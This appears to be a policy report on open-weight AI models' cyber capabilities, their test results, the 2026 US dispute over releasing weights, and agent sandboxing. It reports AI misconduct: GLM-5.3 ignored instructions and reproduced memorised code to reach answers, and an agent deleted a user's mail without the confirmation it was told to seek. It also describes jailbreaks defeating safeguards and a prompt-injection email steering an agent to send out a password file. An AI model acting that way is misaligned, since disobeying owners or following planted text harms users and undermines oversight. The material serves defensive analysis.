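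In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, also rated the model's hacking skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6. It put the model's overall abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In ExploitBench, one of the tests CAISI used, a model has to build the most powerful attack it can for each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

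The next open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not close that gap. AISI and CAISI tested it shortly before the planned release of its weights in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. On ExploitBench, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

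The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's outputs would learn little about hacking. If this is right, the filters on hosted models also limit the hacking ability of open-weight models trained on their outputs.

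A developer can get around that by training the skill directly. Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and held the weights back for two weeks because of the result. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and had restricted Mythos Preview to selected security partners. According to Vonk, they found that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. In a harder test on other open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and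 Opus 4.6 never succeeded.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, which does not sell models, published its own ExploitBench results on 30 October. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞, reports that GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, below its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute checked the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted anything for grading. After the testers changed three settings in how the software passed information to the model, its score rose to 8.34, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. All 41 tasks cost about $679 in total and took 74 hours.

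The table combines the institutes' results. The set-ups differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | ExploitBench score | Flaws on which it ran code of its own choosing (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | 24% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 32% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 (Japanese test) | August 2026 | Not tested | 52% | 7 |
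| Best US closed models in July 2026 | Various | 28.5 | 76% | 20 on average |

The Japanese result supports Anthropic's main finding. If anything, the Japanese test was stricter than CAISI's, since it gave Opus 4.8 a lower score. The failed first run also shows the risk of relying on a low score to call a model safe to release, because an attacker who gets a poor result can change the settings too, with no time limit.

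All these results share a weakness, because the flaws in ExploitBench are public and a model may have seen the fixes or even the finished attacks during training. In a separate test, the security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the firm examined. But memory can't explain all of the model's successes. Vonk describes how one of Anthropic's researchers set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

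Open-weight models therefore lagged closed ones by four to five months in building attacks, from Mythos Preview in April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. The lag seems to be longer for attacks that require many steps. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios in which an agent has to choose a route through a simulated network and recover from failures, and the model completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but it had first seen this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released about eight months earlier, in December 2025. AISI had also found a larger gap on long attacks than on narrow tasks. The longer lag is probably more relevant to misuse of agents, since an agent that breaks into a company has to carry out the whole sequence of steps.

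### What the models refuse

How often an open-weight model refuses depends mostly on whether the request sounds malicious. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks. But when they asked it to build attacks for ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail.

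The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, all of which could serve good or bad ends. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. This fits CAISI's results, because SaferAI's tasks were ambiguous, unlike CAISI's 30 requests. SaferAI sells no competing model, but it isn't neutral on open release. Its head, Henry Papadatos, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

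Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic had an interest in that comparison, but Irregular's test supports the result for GLM-5.3, which refused none of the 13 attack scenarios.

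Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can block those jailbreaks once they know about them. All the refusal rates for GLM models are best cases, because the testers used the models as Z.ai published them. CAISI did not test any copy with the refusals removed.

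Honest users have more reason to care whether an attacker can turn the model against them. CAISI tested this with a simulated office in which an agent handles email, a calendar and documents, some of which contain planted instructions. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for attacks designed for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. An attacker could run such a search against a private copy of GLM-5.2 for weeks without anyone noticing, then use the resulting attack on someone else's agent.

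It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 will follow its owner's rules. Irregular told the model not to write out code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. An owner who tells an agent "never delete mail without asking" should probably test whether it complies before trusting it with the inbox.

### What GLM-5.3 has added so far

Test scores do not measure marginal risk, because they leave out defences and what criminals already have. The unskilled thief already had good tools before GLM-5.3. The attacker in the FortiGate campaign, for example, used commercial AI services. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) makes a similar point about experts, who can already find many of the same bugs as Mythos without such models.

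Existing defences would also stop some of what GLM-5.3 can do in a test. The Japanese institute ran V8 by itself, but in a real browser, an attacker who takes over V8 is still inside a sandbox, a sealed area meant to keep web pages away from the rest of the computer. The sandbox doesn't always hold, since the web page in Anthropic's browser session could read the visitor's files, but an expert was in charge of that session.

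The clearest benefit of open-weight models to criminals is privacy. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that no single difficult task limits cybercrime as a whole, so an agent that criminals run privately could change it by helping with many tasks at once. Criminals could manage teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in. Hosted models can do this work too, but the provider may notice and close the account halfway through.

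*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that on 6 October, more than a month after the model's weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time. An attack that uses a private copy also leaves no logs with a provider, so investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

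Some organisations can defend themselves more easily than others. A company with security staff can use the same open-weight model to look for its own weak points, and this isn't expensive, since an ExploitBench task costs about $17. Japan's institute suggests that companies also use results like its own to decide which flaws to fix first, although it has not tested whether this improves their choices. Papadatos doubts that defenders can keep up. He told reporters that a ransomware gang changes its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare if they use it. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. However, affected machines stay vulnerable until their owners install the fixes, and small firms are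 often the last to do so.

In autumn 2026, GLM-5.3 probably gives expert attackers little extra help and less skilled attackers a moderate amount, mainly against organisations that are slow to update. The evidence about less skilled attackers comes mostly from laboratories.

### Safeguards that can survive a download

If users can remove refusals and filters, the remaining option is to publish a model that lacks the dangerous ability, which a developer can try to do by filtering the training data. Models get most of their knowledge from the first and longest stage of training, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which developers removed texts related to biological weapons before training, and the resulting models knew much less about the subject. One filter used less than 1% as much computing as training the model, but it also removed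 many harmless documents.

Filtering works best when the harmful knowledge makes up a whole technical field. It doesn't work well for general attitudes, such as a willingness to refuse, or for very narrow topics. Results also depend on how the filtering is done, since the version Wallace and colleagues tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. Nobody knows yet whether filtering can work for hacking. A model trained without text about software flaws would be bad at fixing them, which would make it less useful to people who use agents to write code.

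Agents create a further problem for filtering. In one of the experiments, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answer. An agent can search for such a source itself, which a chatbot without web access can't do. A model without this knowledge might search badly, as human beginners do, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

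Other researchers try to build safeguards that survive further training on harmful examples, a property they call tamper resistance. Developers of these methods often report that the safeguards withstand thousands of examples. When other teams attack them, the best last for a few hundred training steps, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Some models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps. But even that much training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so finding suitable training material may be harder for an attacker than the training itself. Tamper resistance could stop a casual user but won't stop a criminal group with a budget.

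Modular training is a newer idea. The developer steers whatever the model learns from dangerous material into a separate set of parameters, then removes that set before publishing the weights. Verified users could still use the complete model on the developer's servers. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed one method, gradient routing, in 2024 and tried it on small models. Modular training would suit biology better than hacking, for the same reason as filtering, and it would not stop an agent from looking up the missing information.

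A developer can also publish part of the model and keep the rest on its own servers, at least for a trial period. This gives the developer time to see how people use the model before deciding whether to publish everything. However, the user's computer has to contact the server for every piece of text, which is slow, and attackers can often reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Because users can't run the whole model themselves, this is closer to a hosted model than to an open one.

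For now, the most practical controls on the largest open-weight models may be those applied by the companies that host them. Few people can run such a model at home. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud, and someone without that equipment will usually send requests to a company that has it. That company can filter requests and close accounts, as Anthropic and OpenAI can. It could filter them with a small open-weight classifier such as Mistral's Shieldstral, which checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Hosts may vary widely in how strict they are. CAISI tested only its own copy of GLM-5.2 and warned that results from hosts' services could differ, especially for safeguards.

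Competition among hosts makes their controls weaker than the ones on a closed model. A user banned by Anthropic has to switch the agent to a model that may be worse at the job, while a user banned by a host can find the same model at another host, or rent machines and install it without a filter. According to 日本時事新聞, Japan's institute cites reports of attackers who avoided paying for machines by installing an open-weight model in cloud accounts they had hijacked. Websites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, can delete versions made for crime but struggle to find them among so many files.

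Honest users who rely on a host also give up some of the privacy that attracted them to open weights, because the host can read their agent's requests. They can still change hosts without changing models, which customers of a closed provider usually can't do. If smaller models become as capable as GLM-5.3, people will be able to run them on their own computers, and hosts will lose what control they have.

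## The dispute over releasing strong models for download

Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, so the political argument is mostly about whether a company should publish a strong model at all, and who should decide. This became a public dispute in the United States in July 2026, and within a few days the main companies had put their positions in writing.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

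The dispute grew out of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. American companies had accused Chinese developers of distilling their closed models on a huge scale. Some Trump administration officials then suggested retaliating with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, according to an August article in Tech Policy Press. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

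On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations answered with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories argue that open weights let a startup or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. They expect competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers to lower prices. They add that customers can keep their own data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights they release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, and ask the government to expand access to computing and pay for shared datasets and testing tools.

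OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the following weekend, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined. On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access and customer control. But he rejected the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before anyone releases a sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

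The two documents are closer than the coverage suggested, since neither supports a ban and both favour testing. They differ on when a developer has to produce evidence. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants the tests done before release. This difference might be minor for a hosted model, because the provider can withdraw it when harm appears. Open weights can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded them, so protections introduced after harm is demonstrated can protect people only from later models.

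OpenAI's position is less clear. On 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. His warning concerns one dangerous skill, so it is consistent with opposing restrictions on open models in general. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had objected to open weights more broadly in mid-July, calling them "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in frontier models, according to a critique by the International Center for Law & Economics.

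### Misuse and national rivalry

People who want to restrict Chinese open-weight models have two worries. One is that criminals or terrorists will misuse a strong model, whoever made it. The other is that China will overtake the United States or make other countries dependent on its technology. Amodei treats these worries separately. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will have the most powerful models, whether or not those models are open. The most dangerous model might be a secret one that only the Chinese army and security services can use. His second concern is misuse by others, and he thinks open weights may well carry more of that risk than closed ones, wherever they come from.

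The two worries appear together in the report that the Republican chairmen of two House committees published on 20 November. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They received documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies choose these models for their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price customers want.

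The chairmen compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a House committee warned about it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because companies can rename them, adapt them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. The comparison is good for the risk of dependence but weaker for the risk of spying, because a model running on a company's own machines doesn't need a connection to its developer. It may still have biases or hidden flaws from its training.

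The same report describes a case of misuse that occurred after GLM-5.3 was released. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports that the chairmen cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case is evidence that attackers use such tools against serious targets, but it does not establish how much the model helped, since people hacked banks long before DeepSeek existed. A rule about which models Airbnb may use would not have protected the banks.

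China's government also has two aims and has not settled how to balance them. In a speech on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness", but his next point was about risk awareness, security and "controllability", as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Some observers took the call for openness as an unqualified endorsement of open weights. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

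Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, because the state already monitors the platforms they would have to organise on. He thinks hacking threats to Chinese interests might change it. Open releases bring China goodwill and customers abroad. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that cheap open models also spread AI through Chinese industry, which produces data for improving the models.

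The table sorts the main proposals by what they would do about each worry.

| Proposal | Effect on misuse | Effect on rivalry with China |
|---|---|---|
| Stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models | Very small, because criminals would ignore it | Less dependence, at the cost of cheap tools |
| Restrict sales of advanced chips | Indirect: slows strong models that US law can't reach | Direct |
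| Act against large-scale distillation | Indirect, for the same reason | Slows Chinese developers' progress |
| Require tests before release | Direct, if Chinese developers take part | Small |
| Pay for American open-weight models | Depends on how safe those models are | Gives buyers an alternative |

### Defenders and attackers

The signatories' claim that defenders gain from wide access is most convincing for software, where a model that finds a flaw can help the program's owner fix it as well as help an attacker exploit it. GLM-5.3 is slightly better suited to the owner, who mostly needs to find and confirm flaws, than to the attacker, who must also turn them into working attacks. Baptista and Chen report that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests the first skill, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. It scored only 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests the second, against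 78.0% for Mythos 5.

Z.ai has made this argument itself. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the flaws were critical or high in severity. According to Axios, it argued on X that an open world "must also have an open shield". Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted organisations, which may not include the volunteers who maintain a small open-source library. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards, accept that the model's capabilities can benefit defenders.

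According to Axios, the security company Dream reported in the week before GLM-5.3's launch that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

Amodei's counterexample is biology, where he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. Giving the same model to every hospital would not close that gap, because the delay comes from testing, making and distributing a vaccine. The July letter bases its argument on cybersecurity and does not mention biology. Its claim about defenders may hold for well-run software companies but not for pandemics, which is a reason to test models field by field before release.

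### Whom a ban would bind

Amodei objects to stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ransomware gang would download GLM-5.3 despite the restriction. He writes that the restriction would mainly protect American AI companies, which include his own, from competition.

A ban on American developers publishing weights would not stop criminals either, because they could use Chinese models. An August article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds that the United States could hardly negotiate safety rules for open models with China if it had no open models of its own. He wants the United States to develop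 safer open models and share its methods, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

These replies are strong arguments against a ban on use, but they don't rule out every restriction. GLM-5.3 takes up at least 217 GB, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), so most users depend on a host. Requiring American hosts to check customers or filter requests would hinder some unskilled criminals whom a ban on use would miss, at least until they found a foreign host. Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. That would be a poorly targeted version of the idea, since an equally capable American model would be just as useful to a thief.

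Licence terms restrain bad actors even less. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but people in China allegedly used them for military purposes.

### Concentration of power

The signatories argue that closed models create "single points of failure" and leave critical technology with a few companies. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a recent example. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June required a licence to export the models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. They stayed off for nearly three weeks, even for American companies whose agents ran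 on Fable.

According to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said in July that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Some businesses began looking for models that neither a provider nor the government could switch off, according to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026).

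Open weights protect people against suddenly losing a model they already have, but do not entitle them to the next one. The House chairmen report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Few organisations can afford to train a strong model, so users of open models still depend on a small group of developers, though less urgently than customers of a hosted service do.

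Ball makes a more radical objection. He thinks a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure because private investors could no longer earn a return. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. Some evidence supports his economic point, though. The House chairmen found that leading Chinese developers make heavy losses and rely on state funds and subsidised computing. Hedlin, who favours open models, reports that some open-weight developers struggle to raise money, and wants the US government to commit tens of billions of dollars to buying models that meet set standards. But state funding is not the only way to pay for open models, because companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft can profit from selling the chips and computing that run them.

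The central control that caused the June shutdown also lets someone intervene when a model proves dangerous. Anthropic disputed how serious the security problem behind the order was. People who agree will see the shutdown as a warning about closed models, while those who trust the government's judgement will see it as a safeguard that open models lack.

### What a delay buys

Keeping a closed model restricted gives defenders time, even if open-weight models eventually match it. The best evidence for this is the 10,000 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's partners found with Mythos Preview. Defenders have a matter of months, since Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of half a year earlier.

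Delaying a model's release can protect against misuse if defenders fix important flaws before criminals get a tool that can exploit them. The usual reply, argued in a July article in Lawfare, is that denying others access doesn't keep the United States ahead. That reply concerns national rivalry, and protection against misuse doesn't require anyone to stay ahead forever.

Organisations outside the chosen group can't use the tool during the delay, and one developer's delay only helps until another publishes an equally good model. A delay is therefore useful mainly when defenders have a specific task to do in that time and long enough to finish it.

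### Options between full release and none

Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should open a model in proportion to the evidence that it is safe. When they wrote in July 2025, developers had no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company could freely publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous. They propose tiers of access instead of a choice between open and closed. In practice, their proposal combines three tools.

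A capability threshold is a limit that a developer or government sets in advance. For example, a developer might promise not to publish a model's weights if the model can build a complete attack on up-to-date software without human help. Such a threshold doesn't restrict small and harmless models, which matters to universities and startups. But people have to measure the capability correctly, and a test can easily miss it, as the Japanese institute's failed first run on GLM-5.3 showed. Developers can also cross a threshold unintentionally. Z.ai wrote in GLM-5.3's model card that the model's hacking capability "developed faster than we expected".

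Pre-release testing provides the measurement. Testers of open-weight models need to examine a copy with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. They also need the power to delay a release, or their findings are only advice. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, recommends that developers of open models concentrate on safeguards before release. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

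With staged access, a developer first offers the model on its own servers to selected partners, then to verified users or the public, and finally publishes the weights if nothing alarming turns up. Each stage produces evidence about how people use the model. Publishing the weights is the only stage the developer can't reverse, so it makes sense to spend most of the time on the earlier ones.

### GLM-5.3's two weeks

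Z.ai tried staged access in August 2026. It had built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, with further training in longer and more varied task environments. Some of that training rewarded the model for finding security flaws. According to DeepLearning.AI, the model also became much better at building attacks, which Z.ai had not intended.

On 14 August Z.ai announced the model and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Selected partners got access first. Z.ai also announced a "trusted access" programme, which would limit the most sensitive security functions to verified users, and a project called Open Source Shield to audit open-source software. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously given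 safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

The delay applied only to the largest model. While it lasted, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, under the permissive MIT licence. The weights of the full model, with 753 billion parameters, followed on 28 August under their own licence. Ifeng's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026) reports that this licence allows commercial use and modification. It requires a security review only when an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion wants to offer the model as a service. The review therefore applies to the largest cloud companies, which probably have the best means of detecting misuse, but not to small hosts with fewer staff.

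The two weeks were long enough to test the model and let partners look at it, but short for repairing software. Anthropic's partners had by then worked with Mythos Preview for more than four months. Z.ai had also named an approximate release date before finishing its assessments, so it was more likely to adjust the safeguards than to cancel the release. Anthropic and Irregular found in tests that the adjustments did not hold up well. On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

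Publishing the weights also undermined the trusted access programme, because people could avoid Z.ai's checks by running the model elsewhere. The company acknowledged that it could not control what they did with it. Hugging Face has recorded about 410,000 downloads of the model in a month and lists 37 compressed versions, which need less memory.

Z.ai deserves some credit for the delay, because it published unflattering evidence about its own product and admitted that the risk was a reason to wait. The delay would have been better if it had lasted months and covered the smaller model, and if Z.ai had stated in advance which test results would stop the release.

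### What export controls could reach

Export controls require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. They have little effect on published weights, which have no exporter to license, and American controls have even less effect on weights that a Chinese company published. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 covered the weights of certain closed models but excluded published ones, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

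Khawam argues that the controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One is access to a hosted model, although the June order showed how crude the result can be. Another is the weights of a closed American model, since the developer still holds them. A government could also require a licence before an American developer publishes a model. That would mean checking who downloads it, which would end open access and still do little about misuse at home, as an earlier article in Just Security pointed out. A licence requirement might also be unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

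Hardware is the main chokepoint outside the United States. Amodei argues that China makes too few advanced chips to train better models than America's unless it gets American chips, so he wants to stop their sale and smuggling to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the new rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries.

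Chip controls may slow the development of new Chinese models, but they can't affect copies of models already released. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 even though the US government had already put the company on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. Amodei attributes this to distillation, which he says needs much less computing than training from scratch and lets Chinese developers partly get around the controls. A shortage of chips may even encourage open releases. Webster notes that Chinese developers struggle to serve their users while also training new models, and publishing the weights lets users supply their own computing.

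### Commercial interests and American policy

Nearly everyone in the dispute has money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when thousands of companies run their own. Among the other signatories, Dell sells servers, Microsoft rents out computing, Hugging Face distributes open models and Mistral makes them. Airbnb and DoorDash save money by using Chinese models.

Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May and earns its money from closed models. A ban on Chinese competitors would help it, which makes Amodei's opposition to a ban more credible. His other proposals would also help Anthropic. Action against distillation protects its product, and mandatory tests would burden it less than a new open-weight developer, because it already runs them. That benefit doesn't make the proposals wrong. OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models but signed the letter, so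 commercial interest doesn't fully predict a company's position.

American policy in late 2026 treats closed and open models differently. Under guidelines that the White House completed in August, makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills are supposed to submit them for government tests before release. The tests are voluntary, though executives think skipping them would be risky. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that open-weight models from American companies are exempt. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, according to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

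Congress has focused on Chinese competition. A bill that was advancing in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The House chairmen made 12 recommendations in November (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, require companies to list the AI components in their products, and start an American open-weight initiative. None of these proposals is law, and none includes a general ban.

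The exemption for American open models is hard to defend as a measure against misuse, because it removes the test from the models that nobody can withdraw. The Tech Policy Press article, which opposes a ban on open models, similarly argues that their developers should not be excused from reducing risks. The exemption has limited effect for now, since most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and outside the guidelines anyway. It will matter more if Washington succeeds in its efforts to build strong American ones.

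## Agent software on the user's own machine: permissions and isolation

What an agent can do on someone's computer depends on the agent software, not on rules about publishing models. The software's settings limit which files, accounts and programs the agent can reach.

### From text to action

Suppose a user asks OpenClaw to clear out old log files. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its input. Here the tool runs commands, and the input is a command to delete a folder's contents, but the command has not run yet, so the folder is unchanged.

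The software first checks the tool call against the user's settings. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five modes for commands on the host machine:

- "Deny" blocks every command.
- "Allowlist" runs only the commands on an approved list.
- "Ask" runs the listed commands and asks the user about the rest.
- "Auto" passes the rest to an automatic reviewer, which may refer them to a person.
- "Full" runs everything without asking.

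When a command needs approval, OpenClaw shows it to the user in the control panel, the Mac app or a chat, and the user can allow or deny it. If nobody is available to answer, OpenClaw denies the command by default. It also ties the approval to the exact command, so nobody can swap in a different one before it runs. Afterwards, OpenClaw posts a note in the agent's session, and the model picks the next step.

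Those notes are not a full log. According to Adversa AI's *OpenClaw Agent Security Risks*, the documented default set-up has no audit log, so a user who suspects a theft may have no record of which passwords the agent read. Adversa sells security services, but its advice to send a record of tool use to a separate monitoring system is sensible.

With a permission check, the agent software holds back a command until someone approves it, so the user doesn't have to rely on the model to retain an instruction. Summer Yue told her agent to confirm before acting, and it deleted her mail anyway.

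Approval prompts still depend on people reading them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved about 93% of prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention as they saw more prompts. It then added a sandbox, which let the agent do more without asking and cut the number of prompts by 84%.

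### A hostile email

Sandboxing means running code where it cannot reach the rest of the machine. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its task requires. Both limit the damage when a prompt injection succeeds.

Suppose the user asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail. One message looks like a notice from a supplier but contains hidden instructions to open the file with the user's cloud passwords and send its contents to a web address.

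With OpenClaw's default settings, commands run on the host machine without a sandbox and without asking the user for approval. A user might ask the agent to summarize mail that contains hidden text telling it to send a password file to an attacker. When the agent fetches the mail, the hidden text reaches the model together with the user's request. Models can't reliably separate material to read from instructions to follow. If the model follows the hidden text, it issues one tool call to read the password file and another to send the contents to the attacker, and the software runs both. The user gets a summary of the mail and sees nothing wrong.

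Now suppose the user has turned on the sandbox and kept the password file out of it. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes the standard sandbox as having no network connection and no administrator rights. The model may be just as likely to follow the hidden text, but the attack fails because the model can't read the file or send anything over the network.

The agent still needs access to the mail. If the user has given it a tool for sending email, the hidden text could cause it to forward the latest message from the bank, and the sandbox wouldn't prevent that. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) makes the same point about anything inside the agent's permitted scope. Least privilege helps more here, because an agent that only summarises mail doesn't need to send any. A user who wants the agent to answer mail can't remove that ability, but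 can require approval for each message.

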